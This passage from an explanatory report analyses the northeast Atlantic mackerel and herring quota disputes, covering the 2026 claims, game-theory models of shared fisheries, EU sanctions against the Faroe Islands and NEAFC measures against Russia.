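Mackerel fishing is seasonal, so crews were losing time while the talks went on. Ireland, Belgium, Germany, Spain, Portugal and Sweden pressed the Commission, in a statement published by the Council of the EU, to act before the ministers' meeting in March. On 30 March, after the talks had failed, the ministers accepted the four states' smaller cut (*EU ups mackerel quotas to match UK despite overfishing concerns*, The Peninsula, 2026). Greenland also adopted the 299,010-tonne total. All six coastal states were now using the same total, as they had in earlier years,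 but still had no agreement on the shares.

No single source lists the complete EU and Greenland quotas. But the Scottish Government's *UK, Norway, Faroe Islands and Iceland reach mackerel arrangement* (2025) projected that all the coastal states together would fish about 107.5% of the total. Subtracting the four states' 79.45% leaves about 28% for the EU and Greenland. The largest part of that 28% that can be identified is the EU's western mackerel quota, which Scholaert gives as 36,759 tonnes.

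| Claimant | Quota for 2026 (tonnes) | Share of 299,010 tonnes | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 91,348 | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Norway | 78,939 | 26.4% | 57.0% |
| Faroe Islands | 35,881 | 12.0% | 69.0% |
| Iceland | 31,396 | 10.5% | 79.5% |
| Russia | 67,548 | 22.6% | 102.0% |
| EU, western mackerel only | 36,759 | 12.3% | 114.3% |
| Rest of the EU's quota, plus Greenland (estimate) | about 47,100 | 15.8% | 130.1% |

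The claims add up to about 389,000 tonnes, 30% more than the agreed total of 299,010 tonnes. Scholaert notes that the European Commission expected the fleets to catch even more, over 400,000 tonnes. Every claimant would have had to accept a cut of about 23% to fit within the total, or 55% to fit within the scientific advice.

### Three accounts of the failure

Østhagen and colleagues reviewed earlier research and drew on interviews with 26 politicians, officials, scientists and people in the industry to find out why the arrangement collapsed instead of adapting when the fish moved. They concluded that several weaknesses reinforced one another. Any state could refuse a new division, and no institution could overrule it. The states also disagreed about zonal attachment, so they had no common scientific starting point. Fishing interests at home left the negotiators little room to compromise.

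In what political scientists call a two-level game, a government negotiates with other countries and with groups at home at the same time, and a deal has to be acceptable to both. Iceland's government had historically wanted nearly the same outcome in fisheries talks as the vessel owners' federation. Mackerel also arrived when Iceland's herring catches were falling and the financial crisis had just hit the country.

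The largest businesses in the Faroe Islands are all connected to fishing, and the government insisted on a larger share than Iceland's. It got 13.35%, compared with Iceland's 12.50%. Demands like this make a deal harder, because raising one state's share then means raising another's too.

Østhagen and colleagues argue that these pressures led every state to hold out for a better deal. They thought a rapid decline in the stock might eventually force the states to renegotiate, though perhaps too late. Events since then partly bear this out. In the autumn of 2025, ICES reported that the stock had fallen below the danger line, and within three months Iceland had joined a sharing deal. But the four states in the deal set a total well above the advised level, and the EU and Greenland stayed outside.

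The study's suggested first step, agreeing on the science, seems less promising. In October 2025, the six coastal states received an updated report on where the mackerel are but still could not agree on shares. Agreeing on where the fish are would let the states agree on each one's zonal attachment, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give it relative to past catches or economic dependence.

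The EU fishing industry argues that the other states took more than their share and then got a deal that confirmed it. In *Four-party mackerel agreement sidelines EU, rewards overfishing and creates unlevel playing field*, the industry body Europêche said the deal "effectively rewards" states for setting excessive quotas. It also said that the four states' combined share of 79.45% leaves too little room for the EU's historical fishing rights. The European Commission complained that the four had signed without consulting it, according to EU Reporter's *Commission concerned about mackerel arrangement*.

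The quota figures support part of this account. In 2020, under the old deal, the EU and the UK had a combined western mackerel quota equal to 39.9% of the catch ICES advised. In 2026, their combined western quota under the EU–UK agreement was again 39.9% of the total. The EU therefore seems to have kept to the old formula, minus the quota it gave up after Brexit, while Norway and the Faroe Islands raised their shares. But Iceland never accepted that formula, which left only 15.6% for Iceland, Greenland and Russia together. The EU's claim to historical rights is also strongest if only the years before the mackerel moved are counted.

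The four states describe their deal as a first step that reduces overfishing while they wait for the others. The Scottish Government expected the coastal states' combined fishing to be 107.5% of the total under the deal, compared with almost 118% without the extra cooperation. Norway's fisheries minister said the agreement "keeps the door open" for the EU and Greenland, FiskerForum reported. The deal does reduce fishing if the signatories would otherwise have set larger quotas, which is plausible given their record since 2010. But the comparison covers only the coastal states, so it leaves out Russia's 22.6%.

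The two accounts also disagree about who excluded whom, as did accounts of the first breakdown. A commentary from The Arctic Institute, *Swimming Away! Arctic Fisheries and International Cooperation*, gives two versions of that earlier dispute. In one, Iceland and the Faroe Islands ignored the agreed quotas and took what they wanted. In the other, Norway and the EU kept Iceland out of the talks to protect their own large shares. Both versions fit the known events, since Norway and the EU refused Iceland a seat for a decade and Iceland set its own quota. By 2025, Iceland was part of the deal and the EU was complaining of exclusion.

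The gap between the coastal states themselves is fairly small. The EU and Greenland claim about 28%, and the other four states have left 20.55%, a difference of about 7.5 points, or some 22,400 tonnes in 2026. If the four gave up those points in proportion to their shares, each would lose a little over 9% of its quota. Norway and the UK together had already given up 5.23 points to bring Iceland in. But closing the gap this way would leave nothing for Russia, and any concession to the EU could become the starting point for the next round of talks. In October 2026, fishermen and processors in the UK, which has the largest quota under the deal, were still calling for a wider agreement, according to Strong.

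## Why did each state gain by fishing above the advice?

The states' mackerel claims for 2026 added up to 130% of the total the coastal states accepted. Any state could have lowered its quota, but the other fleets could then have caught much of the fish it left. Economists study this kind of problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### The fish war

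*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries that fish the same stock year after year. Each country knows that its catch affects next year's stock, and that the other country is making the same calculation.

The stock grows by a simple rule:

next year's stock = (fish left in the sea)^α

The model measures the stock as a fraction of its size when nobody fishes, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and the fleets cut the stock to 25% of that size, it grows back to 50% by the next year, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5.

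Each country values its catch logarithmically, so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one. It also discounts the future, so with a discount factor δ of 0.95, a benefit next year counts for 95% of the same benefit today.

A single owner of the whole stock does best by leaving a share αδ in the sea each year. With these numbers, that is 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%, so the owner catches the other 52.5%.

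Two rivals cannot control each other's catch. The best that either can do is to act as the single owner of whatever the other leaves, which means taking 52.5% of it. Both are doing this when each takes 34.4% of the stock, and together they leave only 31.1%. For n rivals, the formula is:

share left = αδ ÷ (n − (n − 1)αδ)

Setting n to 1 or 2 gives the solutions that *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand* (Masoudi and Santugini, 2014) derives for the same model. The same reasoning gives the solutions for larger n. The table shows the long-run stock and catch if the unfished stock is 100.

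| States fishing | Share left each year | Long-run stock | Total yearly catch | Catch per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 31.1% | 31.1 | 21.4 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 15.3% | 15.3 | 13.0 | 2.6 |

Five rivals take 85% of the fish every year but catch about half as much as a single owner would, because they are fishing a much smaller stock.

The rivals could agree to fish as a single owner would, but each would then be tempted to break the deal. Suppose two states split the single owner's catch, so that each lands 12.5 a year. If one goes back to taking 34.4% of the stock while the other keeps to the deal, the first lands 13.5 a year in the long run and the second 10.3. If both go back, each lands 10.7. Each state therefore catches more by breaking the deal, whatever the other does, but if both break it, both catch less than if they had kept it. The temptation is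 greater in the first few years, when the stock is still large.

Masoudi and Santugini's contribution was to let the countries' demand for fish grow at different rates. They found that a country catches more today if it expects its rival to want more fish later.

### How a partial agreement helps the states outside it

In the fish war, the countries either all cooperate or all compete, but real deals often include only some of them. Pham Do and Folmer (2003), in *International Fisheries Agreements*, worked through an example with four countries, in which country 1 has the lowest fishing costs and country 4 the highest. Each boat catches less as the total amount of fishing rises, and countries that cooperate can use the cheapest fleet among them. The benefits below, in arbitrary units of profit, follow from their formulas.

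| Who cooperates | Members' joint benefit | Members' joint benefit with no deal | Outsiders' joint benefit | Outsiders' joint benefit with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries 1 and 2 | 298 | 365 | 281 | 149 |
| Countries 1, 2 and 3 | 469 | 465 | 215 | 49 |
| All four | 841 | 514 | – | – |

When countries 1 and 2 cooperate, they fish less, and countries 3 and 4 respond by fishing more. Countries 1 and 2 end up worse off than with no deal, while the other two nearly double their benefit. If country 3 joins the deal, the three members gain only 4 units in total, and country 4 gains 166 by staying out.

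If all four countries cooperate, they have 327 more units to share than with no deal, so they could make everyone better off. But a country will join only if its share is at least as good as what it would get by staying out. Country 4 would get 215 by staying out while the other three cooperated, so it would want at least that much. The other countries can reason in the same way. The payoffs from being the only one outside are 387, 348, 278 and 215, which add up to 1,228. They have only 841 to share, so no division would satisfy them all.

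The result changes if one country's departure would end all cooperation. A country that left would then get only what it gets with no deal. These no-deal payoffs total 514, so 841 is more than enough to cover them. Ekerhovd found the same contrast in a model of the blue whiting fishery. A coalition of all the coastal states was unstable when the others could keep cooperating after one left, but stable when a coalition could exist only if every member agreed to it.

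The states have behaved more like the unstable version. After the mackerel arrangement collapsed in 2010, Norway and the EU kept a deal of their own, and when the Faroe Islands left the herring agreement in 2013, the other four parties continued without them for about two years. A threat to end all cooperation may also be hard to believe, because the remaining members may still gain a little by continuing, as countries 1, 2 and 3 do in the example. In a survey of this research, Pintassilgo, Kronbak and Lindroos conclude that the international legal framework is decisive in securing cooperation. The law of the sea lets a state that leaves a deal keep fishing in its own waters.

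A new entrant can upset a stable deal. Pham Do and Folmer explain that the existing members would have to give up part of their quotas, while the newcomer may do better by staying outside and fishing with fewer limits. Ellefsen's *The Stability of Fishing Agreements with Entry* traces the 2010 collapse of the mackerel agreement to the arrival of the fish in the waters of a fourth state, Iceland. Before then, Iceland could gain almost nothing by fishing without a deal. Once its boats could catch large amounts without one, the tiny share on offer gave it no reason to join.

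### Why the agreements on all three stocks broke down

Bjørndal, Arnason and colleagues (2026), in *Instability in International Fisheries Cooperation*, use game theory to explain why agreements on mackerel, herring and blue whiting have so often broken down. The same four economists made much of this argument in a 2022 report for a Norwegian research centre, *Post-Brexit Management of Pelagic Fisheries in the North-East Atlantic*, which lists the conditions for a stable deal. The parties must be able to communicate, and each must expect to do at least as well as it would without the deal. There must be no other deal that could make one party better off without harming another. These conditions must still hold when the fish move, prices change or a new state enters the fishery.

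The northeast Atlantic states share data, agree on technical rules and have often accepted a common total catch. Bjørndal and colleagues argue that the deals failed because some states expected to do better alone, and because the terms stopped working when the fish moved.

The 2021 mackerel quotas show how much a state could lose by joining a full agreement. The declared quotas came to 141.5% of the advised catch. If every state had cut its quota by the same proportion to bring the total down to 100%, Norway's would have fallen from 298,299 tonnes to 210,678. With the same share, Norway would have needed the total to grow by about 42% to get back to its old quota. The stock might have grown if everyone had fished less, but Norway would have taken a certain cut in exchange for an uncertain increase. The other states faced the same choice.

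Bjørndal and colleagues also suggest that states cooperate more readily when fish are scarce. They assume the benefit of a deal rises as the stock shrinks, because a collapse would hurt everyone. Signing also has drawbacks for governments, such as criticism at home. A deal becomes possible when the benefit outweighs the drawbacks for every state. Once cooperation has rebuilt the stock, the benefit shrinks and some states leave, so cooperation may come and go in cycles.

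The record only partly supports this idea. The states made a lasting herring agreement only after the stock had collapsed in the late 1960s and recovered. The blue whiting agreement broke down in 2015, as that stock was recovering from a slump. After a decline in mackerel was reported in 2025, some states reached a deal that included Iceland but not the EU or Greenland. But the herring states renewed their agreement in 2007, when the stock was near a peak of 7 million tonnes, and the Faroe Islands left it while the stock was shrinking.

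### What could pay a state to cooperate?

Toumasatos and Wang (2015), in *A Bioeconomic and Game Theoretic Analysis of the Northeast Atlantic Mackerel Dispute*, estimated the gains from cooperation by comparing the discounted value of all future profits when the states cooperate and when they compete. They used ICES data to estimate how many young fish a given stock produces, and costs from Norwegian boats to estimate profits.

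Cooperation gave a larger stock and higher profits, but a smaller total catch. Cooperation also raises the long-run catch in the fish war, but that model has no fishing costs. Crews and processors may resist a deal that raises profits but lowers the catch, because their work depends on the fish landed. Toumasatos and Wang concluded that cooperation would work only if the states shared the gains so that each did better than it could alone. They tried several ways of sharing, including equal shares and the Shapley value, which pays each state according to the average amount it adds to every possible coalition.

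A side payment makes a deal worth joining, and it need not be money. In these fisheries, states often trade access to their waters. In 2019, Norwegian boats caught 129,355 of their 159,084 tonnes of mackerel (81%) in UK waters. They lost that access in 2021, after Brexit. Faroese boats also had no access to UK waters that year, and they caught only 63% of the 167,048-tonne quota their government had set. A large unilateral quota is worth less to a state whose boats cannot go where the fish are easiest to catch. The lack of access weakened Norway's and the Faroe Islands' alternatives to a deal and gave the UK something to trade. In the 2025 deal, the UK appears to have traded access for part of the other signatories' quota.

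States also swap rights to catch different kinds of fish. Bjørndal and colleagues report that in 2021 the Faroe Islands let Russian boats catch 7,000 tonnes of herring, 14,500 of mackerel and 82,000 of blue whiting in Faroese waters, in exchange for letting Faroese boats take cod, haddock, flatfish and shrimp in Russian waters. The Faroese mackerel and cod fleets both complained about such exchanges because they disagreed about what the fish were worth. Norway has also given Russia a quota of adult herring since the 1980s, which has kept Russian boats from fishing the young herring in the Barents Sea.

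Bjørndal and colleagues recommend widening the bargain. The states could negotiate all three stocks together, so that a state that loses on mackerel could gain on blue whiting, or they could bring in trade. The UK and the EU linked fisheries to trade in their 2020 agreement. Either side may end the fisheries part, but the agreements on trade, aviation and road transport would then lapse too, about nine months later. Leaving would therefore harm either side much more than losing some fish would.

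One obstacle to a wider bargain is that fisheries ministries usually negotiate quotas while other ministries handle trade. If the states cannot reach such a bargain, Bjørndal and colleagues advise them to start with one of the easier stocks and leave mackerel until later.

Linking issues can also spread a dispute. When the herring agreement lapsed in 2003, Norway and its partners suspended most of their bilateral fishing agreements. Norway barred Icelandic boats from landing herring in its ports, so Norwegian processors lost some of their supply.

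### Why did the states not overfish more?

The fish war model predicts much heavier fishing than the record shows. If a single owner would take about 17 of every 100 adult mackerel a year, which is roughly what ICES's target rate implies, the model predicts that seven rivals (the six coastal states and Russia) would together take about 60. Even in 2024, a year of heavy fishing, the fleets took about 24. In 2019, their catch was only 9% above the advice.

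The herring and blue whiting quotas also fell well short of the prediction. From 2016 to 2020, after the agreements for these stocks had broken down, the declared quotas exceeded the advice by 16% to 82% for herring and 26% to 51% for blue whiting. Bjørndal and colleagues call this "remarkable restraint" and suggest that the states may have been cooperating tacitly.

The way governments set their quotas may be part of the explanation. Even without a sharing deal, they usually accepted a common total and claimed a percentage of it. Norway claimed 67% of the herring total in 2017 and 76% by 2020. The size of the overshoot therefore depends on how far the states' claims together exceed 100%. A government may also avoid claiming a share it could not defend at the next talks. This would keep the overshoot much smaller than if each state caught as much as it could.

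A state can also gain by fishing above the advice if its rivals do not punish it. States meet again every year, which gives them a chance to retaliate. In Levhari and Mirman's model, however, each country responds only to the number of fish and ignores what its rival did before, so nobody can punish a state for breaking a deal. *The Great Fish War: A Cooperative Solution* (1982), a later working paper from the California Institute of Technology, examined when a threat of retaliation could enforce cooperation.

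Such a threat can be strong. In the five-state example above, a state that broke a cooperative deal could nearly triple its catch for one year. If the others then abandoned the deal for good, its yearly catch would eventually fall to about half its level under the deal. With a discount factor of 0.95, the loss outweighs the gain.

Other models give less reason for optimism. Hannesson's *Fishing as a Supergame* (1997) found that threats can sustain cooperation over highly mobile stocks only among a fairly small number of parties. The limit depends on their costs and how heavily they discount the future. Punishing a state also hurts the states that punish it, so they may prefer to renegotiate. Cave's *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (1987) therefore examined which agreements in the fish war would survive renegotiation.

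Retaliation over herring was slow and did not restore the agreement. The Faroe Islands raised their quota from about 5% of the total to 17% in 2013. Norway's share of the catch had fallen from an agreed 61% to about 52% by the time it responded with a larger claim in 2017. Other states then raised their claims too. By 2020, Norway's share of the combined quotas was only about 54%, and those quotas were 41% above the advice.

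Concern for reputation may have restrained some governments. Iceland exports most of its fish and wants buyers to see it as a responsible fishing nation. Bjørndal and colleagues think this limits how aggressively it can act, though they could not fully explain why it held back. By 2020, Iceland's herring quota was 17.6% of the advised catch, up from its old agreed share of 14.51%. The Faroe Islands, which depend even more on fishing, had gone from an agreed share of 5.16% to a quota of 21.3%.

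## What did sanctions change?

In Levhari and Mirman's model, a country cannot punish a rival for overfishing. Real governments can do so in several ways, such as closing their ports to the rival's boats or refusing to buy its fish. The EU can do the most damage this way because it is a large market.

### The mackerel dispute of 2010 to 2014

After the mackerel agreement collapsed, Norway closed its ports to Icelandic and Faroese boats carrying mackerel, and in early 2011 the EU announced a ban on Icelandic landings. The legal basis for acting against Iceland was the European Economic Area agreement, which gives Iceland and Norway access to most of the EU's single market but lets a party refuse landings from a shared stock if there is serious disagreement over how to manage it.

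A landing ban applies to boats but not to trade in fish, so Icelandic crews could unload at home and Icelandic processors could still sell the mackerel abroad. The bans do not seem to have reduced fishing, since the fleets together caught more mackerel in both 2011 and 2012 than in 2010.

In October 2012, the European Parliament and Council adopted a stronger law, *Regulation (EU) No 1026/2012*, which lets the European Commission identify a "country allowing non-sustainable fishing" and restrict trade with it. To be identified, a country must have failed in its duty under international law to cooperate in managing a stock that it shares with the EU. It must also have either failed to adopt the necessary rules for its fleet, or adopted rules that disregard other countries' rights and could, combined with everyone else's fishing, push the stock below the level that gives maximum sustainable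 yield. A country cannot defend itself by pointing to a healthy stock if the stock is healthy only because other states restrained their fishing. That rule covers the outsider in Pham Do and Folmer's example, which gains because the members of a deal fish less.

The Commission can restrict imports of the disputed fish and of species caught with it. It can also close EU ports to the country's boats and stop EU companies from selling vessels or fishing gear to that country. The EU must limit its own fishing of the same stock, and it may not use the measures as disguised protection for its industry. The measures end once the country takes adequate steps to conserve the stock, whether or not it has agreed on shares. The UK kept the regulation in its own law after Brexit, so British ministers have similar powers.

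The EU never used the regulation against Iceland, though its officials warned in late 2013 that they would, according to IceNews. In February 2014, the EU instead broke off talks with Iceland, blaming a "lack of cooperation", and a month later it signed the mackerel deal with Norway and the Faroe Islands. Iceland then set its own quota of 147,547 tonnes, about 15% of the advised catch. IceNews gave its earlier share as 16% to 17%, so the threat may have reduced Iceland's share by one or two percentage points, but it did not bring Iceland into a deal.

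The deal did not bring fishing within the scientific advice either. According to IceNews, Iceland's quota was just under 12% of the three parties' figure, which was apparently their total for the whole stock. If so, that total was at least 1.23 million tonnes, over a fifth more than the maximum catch ICES advised.

### The ban on Faroese fish

The herring states agreed on shares in 2007, with 5.16% for the Faroe Islands. For 2013, ICES advised a total catch of no more than 619,000 tonnes, 26% less than the total for 2012. When talks began in October 2012, the Faroese refused to keep the old shares. The other four parties reached an arrangement without them in January 2013 and set aside 31,000 tonnes as the traditional Faroese share. In March, the Faroese fisheries minister announced a quota of 105,230 tonnes, or 17% of the advised total.

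*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 793/2013* (2013) sets out the EU's case against the Faroe Islands. The European Commission calculated that the five parties' limits now came to 692,290 tonnes, about 12% above the advice. The four other parties had kept their limits low enough to leave room for the old Faroese share, so the whole excess came from the Faroese quota. The Commission also complained that the Faroese had not asked for a precise share or proposed a new formula during the talks.

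The Commission formally notified the Faroese government on 17 May, and the government replied within a month. It denied that it had withdrawn from the talks, said that herring had become more common in Faroese waters and argued that the EU had no right to use coercion. The Commission found reports that herring sometimes stayed longer in Faroese waters, but no evidence of a lasting increase.

EU member states voted for sanctions on 31 July. The Faroese prime minister, Kaj Leo Holm Johannesen, called the vote "an unacceptable abuse of power", according to Shetland News' *Faroe fury at sanctions* (2013). Iceland supported the Faroese. Both governments argued that quotas should reflect where the fish were, and the fish were spending more time in northern waters.

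The ban took effect at the end of August. It covered fresh, frozen and canned herring and mackerel caught under Faroese control, and it closed EU ports to the boats that caught these fish and the ships that carried them, except in emergencies. The Commission exempted fishmeal and fish oil, partly because banning them would have hurt Faroese businesses unconnected to the herring fleet.

The Commission gave two reasons for including mackerel in the ban. Faroese boats often catch herring and mackerel in the same haul, so boats fishing for mackerel would keep catching herring. Faroese exporters could also have made up for lost herring sales by selling more mackerel. But the EU and the Faroe Islands were disputing mackerel quotas at the time, so the ban put pressure on the Faroese in both disputes.

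The Faroe Islands were unusually exposed to such a ban. Fish products made up 95% of their goods exports in 2014, and nearly half of all their exports went to the EU (Auld 2017, *Trade Measures to Prevent Illegal Fishing and the WTO*). Johannesen said the EU's economy was 10,000 times bigger than the Faroese one (Government of the Faroe Islands, *WTO Panel established today*).

The Faroese challenged the EU in two legal forums. On 16 August 2013, before the ban took effect, they began an arbitration under the law of the sea over Article 63(1), the duty to seek agreement on shared stocks. In November, they complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in case DS469. Denmark, an EU member, brought the complaint on their behalf. According to Matz-Lück's *The Faroe Islands' Response to EU Trade Restrictions on Atlanto-Scandian Herring*, this was the first time an EU member state had acted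 as a complainant at the WTO. The EU blocked the first request for a panel of judges, but the WTO set one up in February 2014.

It is unclear who would have won. World trade rules generally forbid import bans but make an exception for measures that conserve exhaustible natural resources. A country relying on this exception must not discriminate unjustifiably or use conservation as a cover for protecting its own industry. Auld notes that environmental measures imposed by one country usually fail this test. The Faroese could have pointed to illegal fishing in the EU's own waters or to the breakdown of the talks. Johannesen also claimed that the ban served the EU's fishing industry. The Commission answered that the EU had cut its own herring catch by 26%, in line with the advice.

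Neither case reached a ruling, so it is still unclear whether such a ban is lawful. The EU announced a settlement on 11 June 2014, as *EU and Faroe Islands end 'herring war'* (2014) reported, and the next day the Faroese minister set a herring quota of 40,000 tonnes for that year. The EU lifted the ban in August, just under a year after it began. The two sides then asked the tribunal to end the arbitration, and it did so in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2014). They also closed the WTO case.

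### Did the ban work?

Auld describes the settlement quota of 40,000 tonnes as slightly higher than the 31,000 tonnes that the other parties had set aside. But the 31,000 tonnes was for 2013, and the total for 2014 was much smaller. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 896/2014* (2014), which lifted the ban, stated that the Faroese quota would add 4.4% to the total proposed by the other states. If that total already included the traditional Faroese share of 5.16%, as it had the year before, the new share was about 9.6%. The total would then have been about 418,000 tonnes, and the old share only about 21,600. If the total had not included the old share, it would have been over 900,000 tonnes, which is implausible for a shrinking stock.

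| Year | Situation | Faroese herring quota (tonnes) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Five-party agreement | about 43,000 | 5.16% |
| 2013 | Own quota; EU ban from late August | 105,230 | 17% |
| 2014 | Settlement; EU lifts the ban in August | 40,000 | about 9.6% |
| 2020 | No sharing agreement and no ban | – | 21.3% |

The Faroese cut their quota by 62% in 2014, but part of that cut would probably have happened anyway because the total quota shrank. If they had kept claiming 17% of the total, their quota would have been about 71,000 tonnes. By that measure, they gave up about 31,000 tonnes and still ended with nearly twice their old share.

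The ban probably contributed to this concession, given how much the Faroe Islands depended on the EU market. But the Faroese kept their 2013 quota and lowered their claim only after nearly ten months. By then, the March 2014 mackerel deal had made it easier for them to give up some herring. It raised their mackerel share from about 5% to about 12.7%, giving them a quota some 10,000 tonnes larger than Iceland's.

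In the Government of the Faroe Islands' *Arbitral and WTO proceedings terminated*, Johannesen instead credited the Faroese lawsuits, calling them "a vital tool". That is also plausible, because a defeat at the WTO could have made the regulation much harder to use against anyone else, which gave the EU a reason to settle. The Commission accepted 40,000 tonnes partly because the extra catch would reduce the stock by only 0.4%.

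The concession did not last. The EU lifted the ban "without prejudice" to future Faroese quotas, so it secured no promise about the next year. In late 2018, the herring states agreed on a total for 2019 but again failed to agree on shares, according to Undercurrent News' *Coastal states lift spring-spawning herring quota 35% for 2019* (2018). By 2020, the Faroese claimed a larger share than the one that had led to the ban, and their 2023 quota was also larger in tonnes.

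The EU did not bring back the ban. By then, other states had also raised their herring claims, and Norway's was several times the size of the Faroese one. The regulation forbids unjustifiable discrimination between countries in the same position, so the EU would have struggled to defend another ban on the Faroe Islands alone. A ban is easier to justify when only one state has raised its claim. The 2013 ban briefly changed one state's quota but did not bring the herring states closer to agreeing on shares.

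### The measures against Russia

In June 2026 the other NEAFC members limited Russia's mackerel catch to 1,495 tonnes, about 2% of the 67,548 tonnes Russia had claimed. Because Russia objected and is not bound by the limit, the other members enforce it by withholding services. They refuse fuel to Russian boats that exceed the limit, and their vessels may not take fish from those boats at sea (transhipment). The EU, the UK and Iceland also close their ports to vessels carrying more Russian mackerel than the limit allows.

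The EU applied the measures from 3 July, before they took effect across NEAFC on 28 August, and turned vessels away from its ports over the summer, according to Fish Focus' *NEAFC measures to curb unsustainable Russian mackerel fishing* (2026).

Jonny Hughes of the Blue Marine Foundation called the limit "a pretty obvious quota grab" in Inside Climate News' *Europe Opens a New Front in the Mackerel Wars*. He said Russia had historically caught 20% to 22% of the stock, and that the UK had raised its own share by 10% at the same time. Konstantin Drevetnyak, who leads a Russian fishing industry union, said that 1,495 tonnes "can hardly be called a quota" and that Russia had already cut its limit by 38%.

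A Commission spokesperson denied that the measure gave Russia a quota or transferred Russian quota to anyone else, and described the 1,495 tonnes as a "stock protection reserve level". The spokesperson added that the limit applies only to international waters and that there are no mackerel in Russian waters. But the lack of mackerel in Russian waters makes the limit stricter in practice, because Russia can fish for mackerel only in international waters or in zones where another state lets its boats in. A regulation by the Council of the EU (2026) also makes the limit look like a quota, because it describes the limit as a reserve that Russia may catch.

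The UK's gain is weak evidence for a quota grab. Its share rose from 27.83% to 30.55%, the 10% increase Hughes mentioned, but it got the extra through swaps with Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands six months before the NEAFC measure. His broader point has better support, because the coastal states' own quotas already came to about 107.5% of the total, so they had divided all the fish among themselves before they decided how much Russia could catch.

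The two sides also use different baselines for Russia's share. If Russia's 2026 limit is 38% lower than the year before, its 2025 limit was about 109,000 tonnes. That is 19% of the catch that ICES advised for 2025, which is close to Hughes's figure, but only 14% of what the fleets were expected to catch. The Commission compares 2026 with 2004 when it complains of a fivefold increase. From 2025 to 2026, Russia's claim rose from 19% of the advised catch to 22.6% of the four states' total. If Russia had matched the four states' 48% cut to the total, it would have claimed about 56,700 tonnes.

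SeafoodSource's *North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission continues steps to address Russian mackerel fishing* also questioned NEAFC's use of a percentage, because NEAFC had never agreed on a total catch limit. The members have therefore punished Russia for exceeding its share of a limit that Russia never accepted and that most members had adopted outside NEAFC.

There seems to be no published figure for Russia's mackerel catch since the measures began. According to Europêche, it was already uncertain after NEAFC's November 2025 meeting whether Russia would submit its catch data. Still, there are reasons to doubt that Russia's catch fell much in 2026. The measures took effect across NEAFC at the end of August, late in the season when mackerel feed in northern waters. In September, Norway's marine institute still expected a total catch of about 400,000 tonnes, close to the sum of everyone's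 claims, including Russia's full quota.

Russia also has ways around the restrictions. When the measures began, the EU, the UK and Iceland were applying them in their own waters, but Norway, the Faroe Islands and Greenland were not. The refuelling and transhipment bans apply to other members' vessels, so Russian boats can presumably still use Russian support ships. According to the Commission's release in Perishable News, Russian vessels make more than 100 transhipments a year in NEAFC's area without proper monitoring, and the Commission wants NEAFC to ban the practice for everyone.

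The EU's other sanctions make it harder to judge what the fisheries measures achieve alone. In its 21st package of sanctions against Russia, the EU banned imports of Russian cod and limited other fish imports. Russia could therefore see the mackerel limit as one more sanction over the war in Ukraine and conclude that fishing less would not get it lifted.

So far, the pressure has not produced an agreement. Russia still attended NEAFC's annual meeting in November 2026. *Российская делегация участвует в сессии международной комиссии по рыболовству в Северо-восточной Атлантике* (Sedova, 2026) reports that Kirill Kolonchin, the head of the Russian delegation, blamed the other members for abandoning a coordinated approach and said there was still no deal on sharing the stocks. He also urged everyone to keep to the advised catch, although Russia's own quota for 2026 was over a third of that catch.

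### The stronger regulation that the EU has not used

In 2025, the European Parliament and Council strengthened the EU's Regulation 1026/2012. The original text made a country's failure to cooperate a condition for sanctions but did not define it. The amendment defines it as a failure to hold meaningful consultations in good faith and make a substantial effort to reach agreement. It gives ten examples, including withholding information, causing undue delay, and insisting on one's own position for a long time while others show flexibility. These standards resemble the duties that lawyers have derived from the law of the sea, but the EU can act on them without first persuading an international tribunal.

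Two of the examples of failing to cooperate favour the EU's position in the mackerel dispute. One is ignoring historic fishing activity, which is the basis of the EU's own claim. The other is pursuing or signing a partial sharing deal that leaves out a relevant state during talks on a full deal. The December 2025 deal, which excluded the EU, fits that description. The EU's own 2014 deal with Norway and the Faroe Islands, which excluded Iceland, arguably does too.

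The amendment also slows the procedure. A country used to have one month to reply and correct the problem. It now has up to 90 days to reply, then a reasonable time to correct the problem. If a regional body such as NEAFC manages the stock, the Commission must first raise the matter with that body's compliance committee. In 2013, the ban came about five months after the Faroe Islands announced their quota. The new steps could take longer, and since quotas usually last a year, a fleet might catch most of a disputed quota before any ban began.

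The threat of sanctions did not deter the four mackerel states from signing their partial deal on 15 December 2025. Parliament had approved the amendment on 9 July, according to the European Parliament's *Amending Regulation (EU) No 1026/2012* (2025). At the December meeting where EU ministers set a provisional mackerel quota, several member states had called on the Commission to apply the regulation urgently, World Fishing reported. In February 2026, the Pelagic Advisory Council (2026) asked for an update on the regulation's "possible activation" and warned that long confrontations over a depleted stock "benefit no one".

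In its reply, the Commission called the four-party deal a "missed occasion to efficiently cooperate", according to FiskerForum. By early December 2026, the Commission appeared not to have used the regulation against any of the four parties. If so, the Faroese ban remains the only time the EU has applied it.

The EU had weakened its own case by then. It can restrict another country's trade only if it also limits its own fishing, and in December 2025 it could point to a provisional quota based on the scientific advice. It lost that argument in March 2026, when its ministers accepted the four states' smaller cut in the total catch. The EU could still object to how the four had divided the fish and to its own exclusion, but it could no longer easily accuse them of setting too high a total. Three months later, it relied on their support in NEAFC to pass the measures against Russia.

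## What did certification and retailers change?

The EU needed a regulation, a vote of its member states and a defence at the World Trade Organization to ban Faroese fish, whereas a supermarket can stop buying it on its own. Many shops rely on the blue label of the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), a non-profit that sets a standard for sustainable fishing. The fleets that catch mackerel, herring and blue whiting have all lost that label, largely because their governments could not agree on how to share the catch.

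### How a fishery gains and loses the label

MSC writes the standard but does not judge fisheries itself. A fishing group that wants the label hires an independent assessment company, which scores the fishery on indicators in three areas: the health of the stock, the effect of fishing on the rest of the ecosystem, and the quality of the management.

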